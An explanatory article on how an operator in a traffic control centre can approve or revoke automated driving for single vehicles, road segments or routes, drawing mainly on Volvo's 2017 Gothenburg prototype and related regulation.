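# Human approval of automated driving from a traffic control centre, and the information the operator needs

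## What does it mean for a control centre to approve automated driving?

Some cars, buses and trucks can drive themselves, but only on certain roads and in certain conditions, and conditions change during a trip. Manufacturers, road authorities and researchers have therefore worked on ways for an operator in a control centre to decide when a vehicle may drive itself and when it must stop doing so. The operator may approve automated driving for one vehicle, a stretch of road or a whole route, and may withdraw approval while the vehicles are moving.

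Suppose a car is driving itself on the ring motorway around a large city while the person behind the wheel reads. The control centre receives a report of an accident two segments ahead of the car, a segment being a stretch of road that the centre can open or close to automated driving as a unit. If each segment is two kilometres long and the car has just entered one at 80 km/h, it will reach the affected segment in three minutes. Its own sensors cannot see that far. The operator can leave the segment open, trusting the car to cope with a queue and perhaps a closed lane. Or the operator can close it, and then the person has to take over the driving, or the car has to turn off or stop before it gets there. Neither choice is obviously the cautious one, since a car that stops on a motorway is also a hazard.

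### AD mode and its limits

The car in this example is in automated-driving (AD) mode, so its own system does all the driving, which engineers call the dynamic driving task, and nobody on board has to watch the road. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) includes in this task steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle conspicuous where necessary. Choosing the route is a separate, strategic task. Deciding which roads a car may drive itself on is closer to choosing a route than to steering.

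SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the scale on which the industry grades driving automation systems, from Level 0 to Level 5. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task, according to its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A Level 5 system would have no limits of road or weather, so the levels that matter here are 3 and 4. When a Level 3 system cannot continue, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. That person may look away from the road but has to be ready to respond. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to safety with no human help. SAE and the standards body ISO reissued the scale in 2021, and a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 was among the chief revisions, according to SAE's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

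A takeover is the change from AD mode to driving by a person on board. A safe stop is one the vehicle makes by itself when it cannot continue and nobody takes over. Regulations call the result a minimal risk condition. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) follow European Union rules in defining this as a stable, stationary state that minimises the risk of a crash. They assume that the vehicle always reaches that state safely, which is a strong assumption on a motorway. In Drive Me, its trial of self-driving cars in Gothenburg, Volvo Cars aimed for Level 4 with both takeovers and safe stops. According to Drive Sweden's *Autonomous Driving Aware Traffic Control* (2021), the final report on a prototype control system for those cars, the driver may do other things, and a car that cannot manage a situation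 either hands over to the driver in a controlled way or makes a safe stop.

A system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of road, weather, traffic and other conditions for which engineers designed it. Outside its ODD a vehicle has no prepared response, as Bin, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Automated Vehicle Traffic Control Tower 2*, a project report from KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. A car can check some of these conditions itself, such as which road it is on, how fast it is going and whether rain is obscuring a camera. It cannot check for an accident two road segments ahead, so it may be outside its ODD in three minutes even though the manufacturer mapped the road, the sky is clear and the software is working. People in a control centre who receive reports from elsewhere can know this before the car's sensors detect anything. This earlier warning is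 the main reason for involving them, and its value depends on the quality of the reports.

### Three permissions that share a name

Volvo Cars found in the Gothenburg work that "AD Approval decisions need to happen on many levels", from what the vehicle can technically do up to a government authority. That is true, but it causes confusion because people use "approval" to mean a legal permit, the certification of a road or a decision that an operator makes within minutes.

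A legal permit allows a company to test or run a type of vehicle or a service. In December 2026 the Chinese carmaker BYD had a permit to test Level 3 driving at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Authorities can also narrow a permit within days, as they recently did in California. On 5 November 2026 three driverless Waymo taxis drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing the traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off freeways, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction covers all the state's highways, and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid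 "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the department's reason: "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". The DMV has given no date for lifting the restriction and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Six days from incident to restriction is quick for judging whether a system is good enough for a class of road, but too slow to help a car that is three minutes from an accident. Waymo's own response was a little closer to an operator's decision, because the company could act without waiting for a regulator. It also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the Californian department has no authority. But that pause, too, covered whole freeway networks indefinitely, whatever the conditions on a given stretch.

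Certification applies to a stretch of road. A manufacturer maps the stretch, accepts it for AD mode and adds it to a list of certified road segments, where it stays regardless of day-to-day traffic. The partners in the Gothenburg project expected each manufacturer to have its own list and the lists to grow. In Germany, the lasting limits on where vehicles may drive themselves are partly a public matter, because the law provides for licensed areas of operation. A Level 4 vehicle must be able to go to a minimal risk condition when it reaches the boundary of its area.

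Live approval is permission, given or kept in force during operation, to use AD mode now or on a trip about to start. Revocation withdraws that permission from a vehicle, a segment or a route. The operator in the motorway example has to decide whether to keep or revoke live approval. Only the accident is new; the manufacturer's permit is in order and the segment is still on the certified list.

A car may drive itself only while all these permissions hold and its own technical checks succeed. Through live approval, an operator can therefore withdraw AD mode at short notice where the slower permissions allow it, and later restore it, but cannot extend it beyond what those permissions and checks allow. Opening a segment, for example, does not make an uncertified road fit for AD mode, or make it sensible for a car with a failing sensor to continue.

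According to Drive Sweden's report, Volvo Cars must be able to allow or revoke AD mode in real time because it takes responsibility for the vehicle in that mode. Responsibility alone doesn't require a control centre, since a company could accept it and still leave each car to detect trouble and stop. The case for a control centre also depends on the car sometimes detecting trouble too late, or stopping more often than passengers and other traffic can tolerate. Both possibilities are plausible, but they depend on how well particular vehicles perform and may not hold for every model.

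### Approving is not driving

An operator who grants or revokes live approval does not steer the vehicle. SAE defines remote driving as the real-time performance of part or all of the driving task by a remote driver, including braking, steering and accelerating. In remote assistance, a person at a distance only gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage, so that it can continue its trip. For example, a vehicle might stop in front of a dark shape on the road and send a request. The assistant looks at the camera image, sees that the shape is a shadow and confirms that the way is clear, and the vehicle then drives on by itself.

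Shi and colleagues propose distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving by how the vehicle uses the operator's input. They divide the vehicle's processing into sensing, planning and acting. The operator is assisting if the vehicle uses the input only in sensing or planning, and driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators. An operator could even turn a steering wheel and still be assisting, provided the vehicle used the movement to help interpret the object ahead. By this test, live approval is clearly not remote driving, because a message that a segment is closed to AD mode does not move any actuator, and the vehicle's own system works out how to comply until a person takes over.

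It is harder to say whether live approval is a kind of remote assistance. Shi and colleagues count deactivating a defective vehicle as assistance, even when the operator acts unasked, so revoking AD mode for a single car would presumably count too. In *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) also classify permission to proceed as assistance. But they add that assistance should not be time-critical or safety-critical, and a decision about an accident three minutes away seems to be both. The closest published term is probably Wolf and colleagues' "remote intervention", which covers releasing a vehicle to start or continue by itself and bringing it to a safe stop.

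None of these terms fits a road segment well. They describe one person dealing with one vehicle, often after the vehicle has run into difficulty. An operator who closes a segment decides for every car of that manufacturer heading towards it, including cars whose systems have detected nothing wrong.

The difference affects who should do the job. Wolf and colleagues divide the work of a control centre between a fleet manager, who oversees many vehicles and makes no safety-critical decisions, and a remote operator, who makes such decisions for one vehicle at a time. Closing a segment is a safety-critical decision about many vehicles, so it fits neither role. Wolf and colleagues accept that a fleet manager could order a safe stop, since giving the order takes almost no time, but they are unsure whether someone monitoring a whole fleet would understand the particular situation well enough to give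 it.

### Who knows what, and who can command what

The term "control tower" comes with a comparison to aviation, which researchers have used. KTH's *Automated Vehicles Traffic Control Tower* (2018) notes that aircraft have flown with extensive automation since the 1970s and that aviation still depends on its towers. *Automated Vehicle Traffic Control Tower*, KTH's web summary of the same study, lists helping vehicles determine which roads they are allowed to use as one task of a road traffic tower. The comparison supports having someone outside the vehicle with a wider view, but it is a poor guide to how much power that person has.

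Bin and colleagues define a road vehicle control tower as a "human-supervised entity" that owns a collection of services outside the vehicle. Together, these services "monitor the real-time status and affect the operation of road vehicles", directly or indirectly. The definition uses "affect" rather than "control" because some towers have no direct control over vehicles, especially vehicles they do not own. Their example is a confined area, such as a freight terminal. Whoever runs the terminal affects what an arriving truck does by setting the rules it must follow, without sending it steering commands.

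Three kinds of centre are involved in the motorway decision, and most of them can affect the car only indirectly. The manufacturer's control centre, or a fleet operator's centre in its place, has information about where its own vehicles are, where they are going and what they can handle, and can allow or revoke AD mode for them. Central traffic control, a shared centre that serves many manufacturers, uses pooled traffic, road and weather data to track the state of the roads. It can advise the manufacturers' centres but cannot command their vehicles. The road authority's centre has information about road works, closures and reported accidents on its network, and can set traffic rules and issue warnings.

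In the Gothenburg partners' prototype, news of the accident would pass through all three. The road authority publishes it as a traffic event, a report tied to a place on the road. Central traffic control matches the event to a certified segment and sends AD advice, a recommendation on whether to allow AD mode there. The operator at the manufacturer's centre then decides, and the decision goes out to the cars. Bin and colleagues sketch a shorter path for automated trucks, in which the road traffic manager warns the company that supplies the driving system, and software or an operator at that company plans a route around the accident.

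In both designs, the company makes the decision using information from the public side. California goes further in emergencies by letting local emergency officials send manufacturers a geofencing directive, an order that marks out an area. Manufacturers must direct their fleets to leave that area within two minutes of receiving it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Such an order revokes approval for an area, and the manufacturer's centre passes on the officials' decision. The order need not end AD mode in the cars that receive it. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so it complies by driving itself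 out of the area.

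## How did the Gothenburg prototype let an operator allow or revoke AD mode?

The Gothenburg partners gave Volvo Cars' control centre the final decision on when its cars could use AD mode, because Volvo would be responsible for the cars in that mode. They expected other manufacturers and fleet owners to need the same control over their own vehicles, so they designed a system that many companies could share, although Volvo was the only manufacturer in the project.

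The project ran from October 2016 to July 2017 on a grant of SEK 12.06 million from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, according to the agency's project record, *AD Aware Traffic Control*. Volvo coordinated the work. Carmenta, a Swedish maker of map software for command centres, built the central traffic control application. Ericsson, the telecommunications company, hosted it and ran the messaging between the partners' computers. Trafikverket, the national road authority, supplied traffic data and, with the City of Gothenburg, looked into what public bodies might want from such a system. The partners' final report of July 2017 contains the most detailed account of the design, and is the first part of Drive Sweden's *Combined Final Reports for Autonomous Driving Aware Traffic Control* (2019).

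### From an accident to a message in the car

Two centres closing the same stretch of road have to agree on where it begins and ends. Volvo had mapped the ring motorway around Gothenburg in more than 1,000 pieces, which the team merged into 17 segments to make them easier to handle. Volvo's cloud published each segment with an identifier and a version number. Software at central traffic control then located the segment on its own map, which used Trafikverket's national road database. It did this with OpenLR, an open method of describing a place on one digital map so that a computer can find it on another. Matching can go wrong, for instance by putting a segment on the opposite carriageway, so central traffic control sent the result back to Volvo for a manual check.

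Volvo's cloud also reported which segments were open to AD mode, which gave the operators at both centres the same picture. If an accident then blocked a lane on one of the 17 segments, the system worked like this:

1. Trafikverket published the accident as a traffic event in DATEX II, the European standard for exchanging traffic data.
2. Software at central traffic control placed the event on the map, found that it lay on a certified segment and put a warning on the operator's screen.
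3. The central operator decided whether to act. If so, the operator prepared and published AD advice, which recommended disabling AD mode on that segment and gave the cause.
4. An operator at Volvo's control centre decided whether to follow the advice.
5. If the operator revoked AD mode, Volvo's cloud sent the segment's new status to the cars. It also sent the status to central traffic control, where the software updated the map automatically.

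The software raised warnings for accidents, major obstacles and dangerous road conditions shown in the weather data. The partners also wanted it to give advice about lane closures, construction sites and faulty signs.

Two people thus had to act before a segment closed on central traffic control's advice, and it stayed open if either hesitated or thought the event unimportant. This guards against needless closures but makes missed ones more likely. If each operator independently acted in time on 95 per cent of serious events, only about 90 per cent of those events would lead to a closure. Volvo's operator could presumably close a segment without advice, since the company's own screen also showed traffic events and nothing in the design required the operator to wait.

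It is unclear how long all this took. The delay matters a great deal for a car three minutes from an accident, but in August 2018 the partners still listed it as something to evaluate, along with the time that processing and decisions would add. The list is in Drive Sweden's *AD Aware Traffic Control Cloud* (2018), the slides from a demonstration of the follow-up project.

According to the same slides, Volvo's cloud was to act as an extra sensor for the car. It would send each car an OK or not-OK signal, which would help determine whether the car offered AD mode to the driver. Even after an operator approved a segment, the driver therefore still had to choose AD mode.

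When a driver entered a route, Volvo's control function could also query central traffic control about its segments, then allow or refuse AD mode on each one and report the result back. The driver could in principle learn before leaving that part of the route was closed to AD mode. In the team's trials, decisions to grant or revoke approval depended mostly on traffic events. Weather mattered less because Volvo had not been able to test the accuracy of the road-condition data.

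### Why there were two centres

The partners split the job between central traffic control and Volvo, although a single centre with a single operator would have been quicker and simpler. They did so because central traffic control had the wider view of the roads, while only Volvo knew where each of its cars was and what it could handle. If road workers had closed a lane with cones, for example, a recent model might merge without difficulty while an older one could not, and an operator at central traffic control could not tell which was approaching. According to Drive Sweden, the function that allowed or revoked AD mode therefore had to sit in the manufacturer's cloud.

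This argument supports keeping the decision with Volvo, but it is a weaker reason for having a second person. A model's capabilities are not personal data, and Volvo could have told central traffic control which events each model could handle. The design partly did this, because central traffic control was to publish advice "as defined by each OEM" (original equipment manufacturer, the industry's term for a carmaker). Volvo's operator could still add information about particular cars, which the shared centre was not supposed to have.

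To protect privacy, Volvo's cloud was to pass on only combined figures for each segment: the average speed of cars in AD mode, the number passing per hour and the number per kilometre. A record of where a car goes each day shows where its owner lives and works, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company may do with such records.

Similarly, Volvo would not reveal the position of a single car that had made a safe stop. It would alert central traffic control only when several cars had made safe stops close together in place and time. The partners gave the example of three safe stops within three kilometres and three minutes.

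Aggregated data hides individual cars only when there are many of them. If only one car is driving itself on a segment, the average speed is that car's speed, and anyone who can read the message knows roughly where it is. The rule for safe stops has a worse problem, because even one stationary car on a motorway is a hazard. With only a handful of cars on the road, three stops that close together would hardly ever happen, so the shared centre would have had to learn of a stopped car in some other way, perhaps from a passing driver. Trafikverket had included the time and place of safe stops in its list of data it would like from the Drive Me pilot. A message giving the place of the stop but nothing about the car might have both alerted the centre and protected privacy, although a lone test car would still have been easy to identify.

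The partners argued for a shared centre, although Volvo could have collected the public data itself. Without one, each manufacturer would have to build its own connections to the same sources. They also argued that the more connected vehicles report what they meet, whatever their make and whoever is driving them, the less often a car in AD mode will encounter something that nobody has noticed. Volvo's cloud could already share combined data on slippery roads and on cars using their hazard lights. Twelve trucks that shield road works in Gothenburg also sent warnings, through a data exchange that Ericsson had built for an earlier project, Nordic Way.

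Volvo's conduct during the project suggests that pooling would not be easy. It postponed collecting measurements from its cars because it had not settled how far the GDPR allowed it to share them. It also postponed its own weather-based approvals while it considered using a weather service it already had. A shared centre is most useful when companies both contribute to it and rely on it, and Volvo, the only company involved, was undecided about both.

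The partners also left the question of who would run the centre to further study. They favoured a public-private partnership in which Trafikverket made the first investment, Ericsson and Carmenta provided the service, and user charges eventually covered the costs. But they warned that, with the law on self-driving cars still unclear, perhaps nobody would take responsibility for running the centre, and each manufacturer would then build its own.

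### What the partners added to DATEX II

DATEX II gives road authorities a common way to describe accidents, road works and weather, but it had no way to state whether AD mode was advisable on a stretch of road. Users can extend it under fixed rules, so the partners modelled their messages on the existing ones and added what was missing.

| Message | Sent by | What it carried |
|---|---|---|
| CertifiedRoadPublication | Volvo's cloud | The certified segments |
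| AdTrafficControlAdvice | Central traffic control | Advice on whether to allow AD mode on a segment |
| AdTrafficFlow | Volvo's cloud | Speed, flow and concentration of cars in AD mode |
| SituationPublication | Volvo's cloud | Safe stops, in combined form |
| RoadWeatherResponse | Central traffic control | Road weather for the segments that Volvo asked about |

The partners wanted other manufacturers to join, so they began a proposal for the European standards committee that maintains DATEX II instead of building a private format between Volvo and Carmenta, which would have been quicker. They also found that the shared vocabulary was as much of a problem as the format. If one company uses "certified segment" for a road that it has mapped and another uses it for a road that is open now, a correctly transmitted message can still lead to the wrong decision. Drive Sweden therefore lists precise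 common terms as one of the project's main needs, one that grows as software takes over more of the decisions.

The messages also had to be hard to forge. An impostor posing as central traffic control might persuade an operator to revoke AD mode for every car on a segment, and one posing as Volvo might report a closed segment as open. Ericsson encrypted the messages between the clouds and required each party to identify itself with a user name, a password and a digital certificate. It also split the messages into nine queues and controlled who could read from or write to each.

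The only threat Volvo named was losing the information, either because the data stopped or because the platform went down. This mattered because Volvo's own operator's screen depended on the platform to work properly. An operator who receives no reports can't tell from that alone whether the road is clear or the connection has failed. A light on the screen at central traffic control showed whether the outside connections were running, but it couldn't reveal an accident that nobody had reported.

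### What the project tested

The team held four internal demonstrations at Volvo between January and May 2017 and a public one on 27 June at Lindholmen Science Park in Gothenburg. About 50 people from 25 organisations attended the public event, according to Vinnova. Messages went from the car to Volvo's cloud, on to central traffic control and back. The plan for that spring was to run the system with a small number of Drive Me test cars on public roads in the city, and the partners counted this as part of the June event. In a separate test near the Norwegian border, a report of a vehicle blocking the road went through the Nordic Way exchange and appeared on the central operator's map.

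These trials showed that the parts could work together, but they could not show that operators made good decisions or that anyone was safer, because the team had no customers in self-driving cars and no comparison with cars that drove without a control centre. The partners conclude at one point in the final report that the platform increases road safety. Elsewhere they more accurately describe its benefits as "still very much an analysis on paper", since nobody had used it in real production.

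They reported that Volvo was the only manufacturer connected, the area was small, and there was so little data that getting an overview was "a simple task". Carmenta wanted tests with more data, a larger region and more manufacturers. It also wanted software to send some of the advice that its operator had sent by hand.

The project would have learned most from adding a second manufacturer. Its segments would start and end in different places from Volvo's, so one accident might affect a single Volvo segment but two of the other company's. Central traffic control would then have to track a road that was open for one make of car and closed for another, and send different advice to each. The whole case for a shared centre depends on this ability, which the project could not test with only Volvo connected.

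Some later descriptions give the project more credit. Drive Sweden's web page *AD Aware Traffic Control* mentions an interface for authorities to shut down roads. But according to the final report, the work on interfaces for authorities was a preliminary study built around a workshop with about 15 participants, and Trafikverket influenced the cars through the events it published and two operators' decisions about those events. Hellåker, Gunnarson and King (2019), in *Drive Sweden*, call the project one of the programme's most important accomplishments of the previous year. Gunnarson and King had also helped to write the project's final report, so this is the view of people who took part.

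Operators at Trafikverket and at Trafik Göteborg, a local traffic centre, also saw the central system, and the partners reported that it met expectations for future traffic management. The operators' reaction is useful because they did similar work every day, but they only watched a demonstration and were not asked to manage a busy road with the system.

### What became of Drive Me

When the project ended in July 2017, the Drive Me pilot was a few months away. The partners intended to give the platform a real trial in the pilot and learn from it. Volvo had announced Drive Me in 2013 as a test of 100 self-driving cars, starting in 2017, with members of the public in the driver's seat.

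In December 2017 Volvo Cars changed its plan from 100 cars to 100 people over four years, as Automotive News Europe's *Volvo's Drive Me takes detour on road to full autonomy* (2017) reported. Participants would start with the Level 2 driver assistance already available to any buyer of the same model. At Level 2 the car helps with steering and speed while the driver watches the road. Volvo Cars had delivered cars to two families and told them to keep their hands on the wheel and supervise the driving at all times. It still promised to have a fully autonomous car on the market by 2021. In *Volvo dials down the hype on automated driving trial* (2018), the European Transport Safety Council, an independent safety body, described the change as a reality check after years of hype.

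Volvo's stated reasons for changing the plan had little to do with control centres. Marcus Rothoff, who directed the company's autonomous driving programme, told Automotive News Europe that sensors and processors were improving so quickly that Volvo wanted to choose them as late as possible. The car's electrical architecture had also been a much bigger challenge than expected. And customers would have to trust the system and find it worth the extra cost, which Volvo's chief executive had put at close to $10,000. The change of plan is therefore not evidence that live approval had failed, but it did mean that nobody would test it with customers.

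Five families had Drive Me cars for a year and a half. *Human Expectations and Experiences of Autonomous Driving* (Rydström, Pink and colleagues, 2018), based on visits to the families' homes and rides with them to work, reports that the law and technical limits allowed them to use the cars only in a semi-autonomous way. The cars could keep their speed, distance and lane in many situations, but the driver had full responsibility throughout. The families grew used to this and worked the assistance into their routines. Some drivers learned to use the setting for the distance to the car in front to let other cars merge or keep them out. These findings concern driver assistance, since the drivers were never free to look away.

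This removed the premise of the control centre, because the driver always remained responsible in these cars. In August 2018 the partners still expected to run their system alongside Drive Me from September to December. Even if they did, an OK signal from Volvo's cloud could not have allowed these drivers to stop watching the road, and a not-OK signal would have reached someone who was already supervising the car.

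The larger research project behind Drive Me ended in October 2019 after five years. Vinnova's *Autonomous Driving Effects on Sustainable Transportation (ADEST)* gives the project's ODD as urban motorways on the Gothenburg ring in daylight and good weather. In December, when the sun in Gothenburg rises shortly before nine and sets at about half past three, the daylight limit would have ruled out AD mode for most commutes, whatever an operator decided. The safety and traffic results that Vinnova lists, including an estimate that automated vehicles could avoid crashes better than an attentive and skilled driver, come from computer simulations, test-track experiments with supervised automation, and analyses of traffic and accident data. None come from members of the public using AD mode on the ring.

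There seems to be no public record of a manufacturer using the 2017 design in regular service, but later research projects built on it. Vinnova's *AD Aware Traffice Control* describes a follow-up that added the routes of fire engines and ambulances to the AD advice. Drive Sweden's *Advanced Cooperative Driver Assistance* describes another, which passed messages between vehicles from Volvo and CEVT, a development company in Gothenburg, in a demonstration in November 2019. This put a second company's vehicles on the platform, although both companies belonged to the Chinese group Geely. Drive Sweden also lists two later projects, AI Aware and AI Aware Scale Up, which shifted towards predicting traffic events.

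Volvo came back to the idea of taking responsibility when it announced Ride Pilot, a system for its electric flagship. Ride Pilot would let the driver read or rest while "Volvo Cars takes responsibility for the driving", in the company's words as quoted in Auto Express' *Volvo announces autonomous Ride Pilot system for all-new XC90*. The system was to use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Volvo has since dropped lidar from its 2026 models, according to Ismail's *Volvo Has Dropped Luminar and Lidar for 2026 Models*. It has also abandoned the functions it had planned around the sensor and is paying each Norwegian owner of a lidar-equipped car 18,000 kroner, according to AutoTechInsight's *Volvo pays US$1,900 to Norwegian EX90, ES90 owners over lidar drop*.

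## What changes when the decision covers one vehicle, a road segment or a whole route?

According to Drive Sweden, the operator in Volvo's Gothenburg prototype could allow or refuse AD mode for a single car, a road segment or an entire route. A mistake about one car mostly affects the people in and around it, but a mistake about a segment affects every car of that make heading there. The decisions also overlap. For example, a car with a failing sensor may be heading for a closed segment on a route the operator approved earlier. A control centre therefore needs a rule for combining the decisions.

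### One car

For a single car, the operator has to decide whether the vehicle is fit to drive itself now. A fault usually prompts this decision. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) divides the conditions of an operational design domain (ODD) into the surroundings, the behaviour of the driving system and the state of the vehicle, which includes conditions such as a minimum tyre pressure.

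The car can check most of its own state and will usually detect a fault before the control centre does. *APIKS* (2025) describes a software framework in which a layer on board the vehicle interprets live data and helps to determine which automated functions are available. An operator is more useful for information that one car cannot get alone, for instance that several others with the same software have made safe stops that morning. *C-V2X Use Cases Volume II* (2020), a catalogue from 5GAA, an association of car and telecommunications companies, lists cancelling AD mode from outside the car ("Remote Automated Driving Cancellation") separately from remote driving.

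If the operator wrongly leaves AD mode on, one faulty car keeps driving itself in traffic. If the operator wrongly revokes it, someone in the car has to take over the driving, or a driverless car stops and waits for help.

A software fault doesn't fit well into a decision about one vehicle, a road segment or a route. Three safe stops close together suggest a problem with the road, but three on different roads by cars with the same software version suggest a problem with the software. The operator would then want to revoke AD mode for every car with that version, wherever it is. A control centre with only those three options would have to revoke approval car by car or for every road.

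### One segment

For a road segment, the operator decides whether the company's cars can drive themselves there, based on what has happened on it, typically an accident. In the follow-up project of 2017 and 2018, the Gothenburg partners added an approaching fire engine as another trigger. Human drivers pull over to let it through, but Volvo's cars in AD mode kept to their lane. Volvo therefore decided to revoke AD mode on any segment with an emergency vehicle on it and have the drivers take over.

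Central traffic control predicted the fire engine's path and sent advice at three levels of probability. It sent "risk of" as soon as the predicted path included a certified segment, "probable" when the fire engine was 60 seconds away, and "certain" when it was on or very close to the segment. Volvo's cloud closed the segment automatically at "certain" and reopened it once the fire engine had left.

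Waiting for "certain" advice avoids closing a segment for a fire engine that turns off before reaching it, but gives drivers less time to take over. Volvo seems to have waited too long, judging by the project's records. During two weeks in November 2018, central traffic control sent "probable" advice for 712 combinations of incident and segment, and "certain" advice for 698. If these counts describe the same events, as they seem to, nearly every fire engine that came within a minute of a segment went on to reach it. Closing at "probable" would have caused few needless closures and given drivers up to a minute more.

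A wrong decision about a road segment does more harm when traffic is heavier. Suppose 200 of the company's cars pass through a segment in AD mode each hour. If the operator closes it needlessly for an hour, 200 people have to take over driving, each with a small risk of doing it badly. If the operator wrongly leaves it open, 200 cars an hour meet the hazard until somebody notices.

### A whole route

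"Route" can mean a road that many drivers use, such as the whole Gothenburg ring, or the trip that one driver is about to make. In a storm, the operator has to decide whether to close the whole road to AD mode. This decision affects every car on the road at once, so a needless closure takes AD mode away from all of them, while failing to close the road when necessary may leave many cars to reach their limits within the same few minutes.

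For automated buses, the whole route is a natural unit of approval, because each line follows a fixed route that its operator can certify as a whole. According to Drive Sweden's report, the traffic controllers of such services will probably need the same information as Volvo's operator. Closing one segment in the middle of a line can stop the service unless the bus has another way round.

For a private trip, the Gothenburg design used the pre-trip query. Volvo's control centre asked about every segment of the driver's route, allowed or refused AD mode on each one, and reported the status back.

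This last step treats two kinds of refusal the same way. If an accident has closed a segment to all of Volvo's cars, it is correct to report the segment to central traffic control as closed. If Volvo refuses only because this car is an older model that cannot cope with heavy rain, the same report would be wrong, because the segment is still open to newer cars. In that case, the centre needs to record the refusal against the trip and leave the segment's status unchanged.

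A useful query also has to cover the time when the car will reach each segment. With 17 segments of two kilometres each, a car travelling at 80 km/h reaches the last one 24 minutes after it enters the first. The operator therefore needs current conditions for the first segment and a forecast for the last. The weather service that the partners tested gave forecasts in 15-minute steps for the next two hours. In principle, the software could have used the forecast for the car's expected arrival at each segment, although accidents can't be forecast in this way.

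The query is valuable because it comes early. Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues (2023) point out in *Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness*, a report for Europe's national road directors, that a driving system has more ways to respond when information arrives sooner. Before departure, the driver can leave later, choose another road or accept driving part of the trip manually. When the vehicle is three minutes from an accident ahead, manual driving may be the only option left.

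Software could also choose the route that keeps the car within its ODD for longest. It would have to weigh the extra distance against the time the driver gains, since a long detour to avoid two minutes of manual driving would rarely be worthwhile.

### When the decisions conflict

A car may use AD mode on a segment only if the vehicle is fit, the segment is open and no wider ban applies. The wider ban might be a storm closure of the whole route or a restriction by the authorities. As a logical rule:

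*AD mode available = vehicle fit AND segment open AND NOT wider ban*

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) specifies an operational design domain (ODD) as a collection of statements about attributes such as weather and traffic. The combination rule adds the operator's decisions to those statements.

A refusal at any level therefore overrides an approval at any other level. If the operator approves a route at 8:00 and closes one of its segments at 8:10, the closure applies on that segment. The rule excludes AD advice because it is only a recommendation.

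Lifting a refusal is harder because a segment can be closed for more than one reason. Suppose an operator has closed a segment because of an accident, and a fire engine then drives along it. If the system stores only one open/closed status per segment, the software could reopen the segment when the fire engine leaves, even though the accident is still there. A safer design keeps a list of closures for each segment, with the cause of each and who ordered it, and opens the segment only when the list is empty. A new approval can then replace an old refusal only if it comes from the same source and concerns the same cause.

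The rule that "no beats yes" also doesn't settle what a car already inside the segment should do. A manufacturer might want its driverless taxis to stop when a segment closes, while Californian emergency officials might order every vehicle out of the same area. Both orders are refusals, but a taxi cannot obey both. The control centre has to distinguish between orders not to enter, orders to leave and orders to end AD mode. In this case, the officials' order to leave must take priority.

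Not everyone thinks that public traffic managers should give such orders. The road directors asked whether a traffic control centre would ever need to stop automation or impose it. Vreeswijk and colleagues hold as a principle that traffic management will not switch automation on or off, but should inform driving systems and give them strategic guidance. On this view, the manufacturer decides whether its cars may drive themselves on a segment, and any wider ban comes from regulation.

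### How often is the whole route open?

Suppose a route has 17 segments, each open to AD mode 99 per cent of the time. If closures are independent, as unrelated accidents roughly are, the chance that the whole route is open is 0.99 to the power of 17, or about 84 per cent. If every closure has a common cause, such as a storm that closes all the segments at once, the whole route is open 99 per cent of the time.

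Real roads fall between these two cases. If storms cause half of each segment's closed time and local events cause the other half, the whole route is open about 91 per cent of the time. In the worst case, where no two closures ever overlap, the route would be open 83 per cent of the time, only slightly less than if closures were independent.

If the segments are equally long, the average driver loses AD mode on 1 per cent of the distance, whether segments close independently or together. When they close independently, about one trip in six has a closed segment, usually only one, whereas when a common cause closes them all, one trip in a hundred has no AD mode at all.

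It therefore matters whether somebody on board can drive. A private car can use AD mode on 16 segments while its driver handles the seventeenth, so refusing the whole route because of one closure would needlessly rule out AD mode on the other 16. A driverless taxi needs every segment to be open, or a detour around any that is closed. If each segment is available 99 per cent of the time, the taxi company could have to turn down or divert one trip in six.

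The choice of weather data can also cause several segments to close at once. Sweden's weather agency, SMHI, gave the Gothenburg project road forecasts for only three points near the test route, and the software assigned each of the 17 segments the forecast from the nearest point. With this data, a bad forecast at one point could close several segments even if only one was icy. The commercial service that the project mainly used had 77 points along the same road.

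A route that is open at departure may not stay open. If closures are independent and last half an hour on average, about 8 per cent of half-hour trips that begin with every segment open would meet a new closure ahead of the car. Pre-trip approval can help a driver plan, but the operator still has to be able to revoke it during the trip.

### Short stretches and rapid switching

Approving every open segment can make the driver and the car swap control too often. If a two-kilometre open segment lies between two that are closed to automated driving, the driver could hand over to the car for 90 seconds and then have to take over again. Many drivers would not bother to hand over for so short a stretch. *Smart Roads Classification* makes a similar point about winding roads, where a driver would probably turn off a system that keeps disengaging.

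A manufacturer could set a minimum, for example by offering AD mode only when at least five minutes of open road lie ahead. At 80 km/h, this takes four two-kilometre segments. If segments 4 and 8 of the 17 are closed, the car would offer AD mode only from segment 9 onwards, so the driver would lose it on eight segments, six of them open. That is a large loss, and a company might prefer to show the driver the short stretches and let the driver choose. In either case, somebody has to consider the whole trip, because the status of a single segment doesn't show whether it is worth using.

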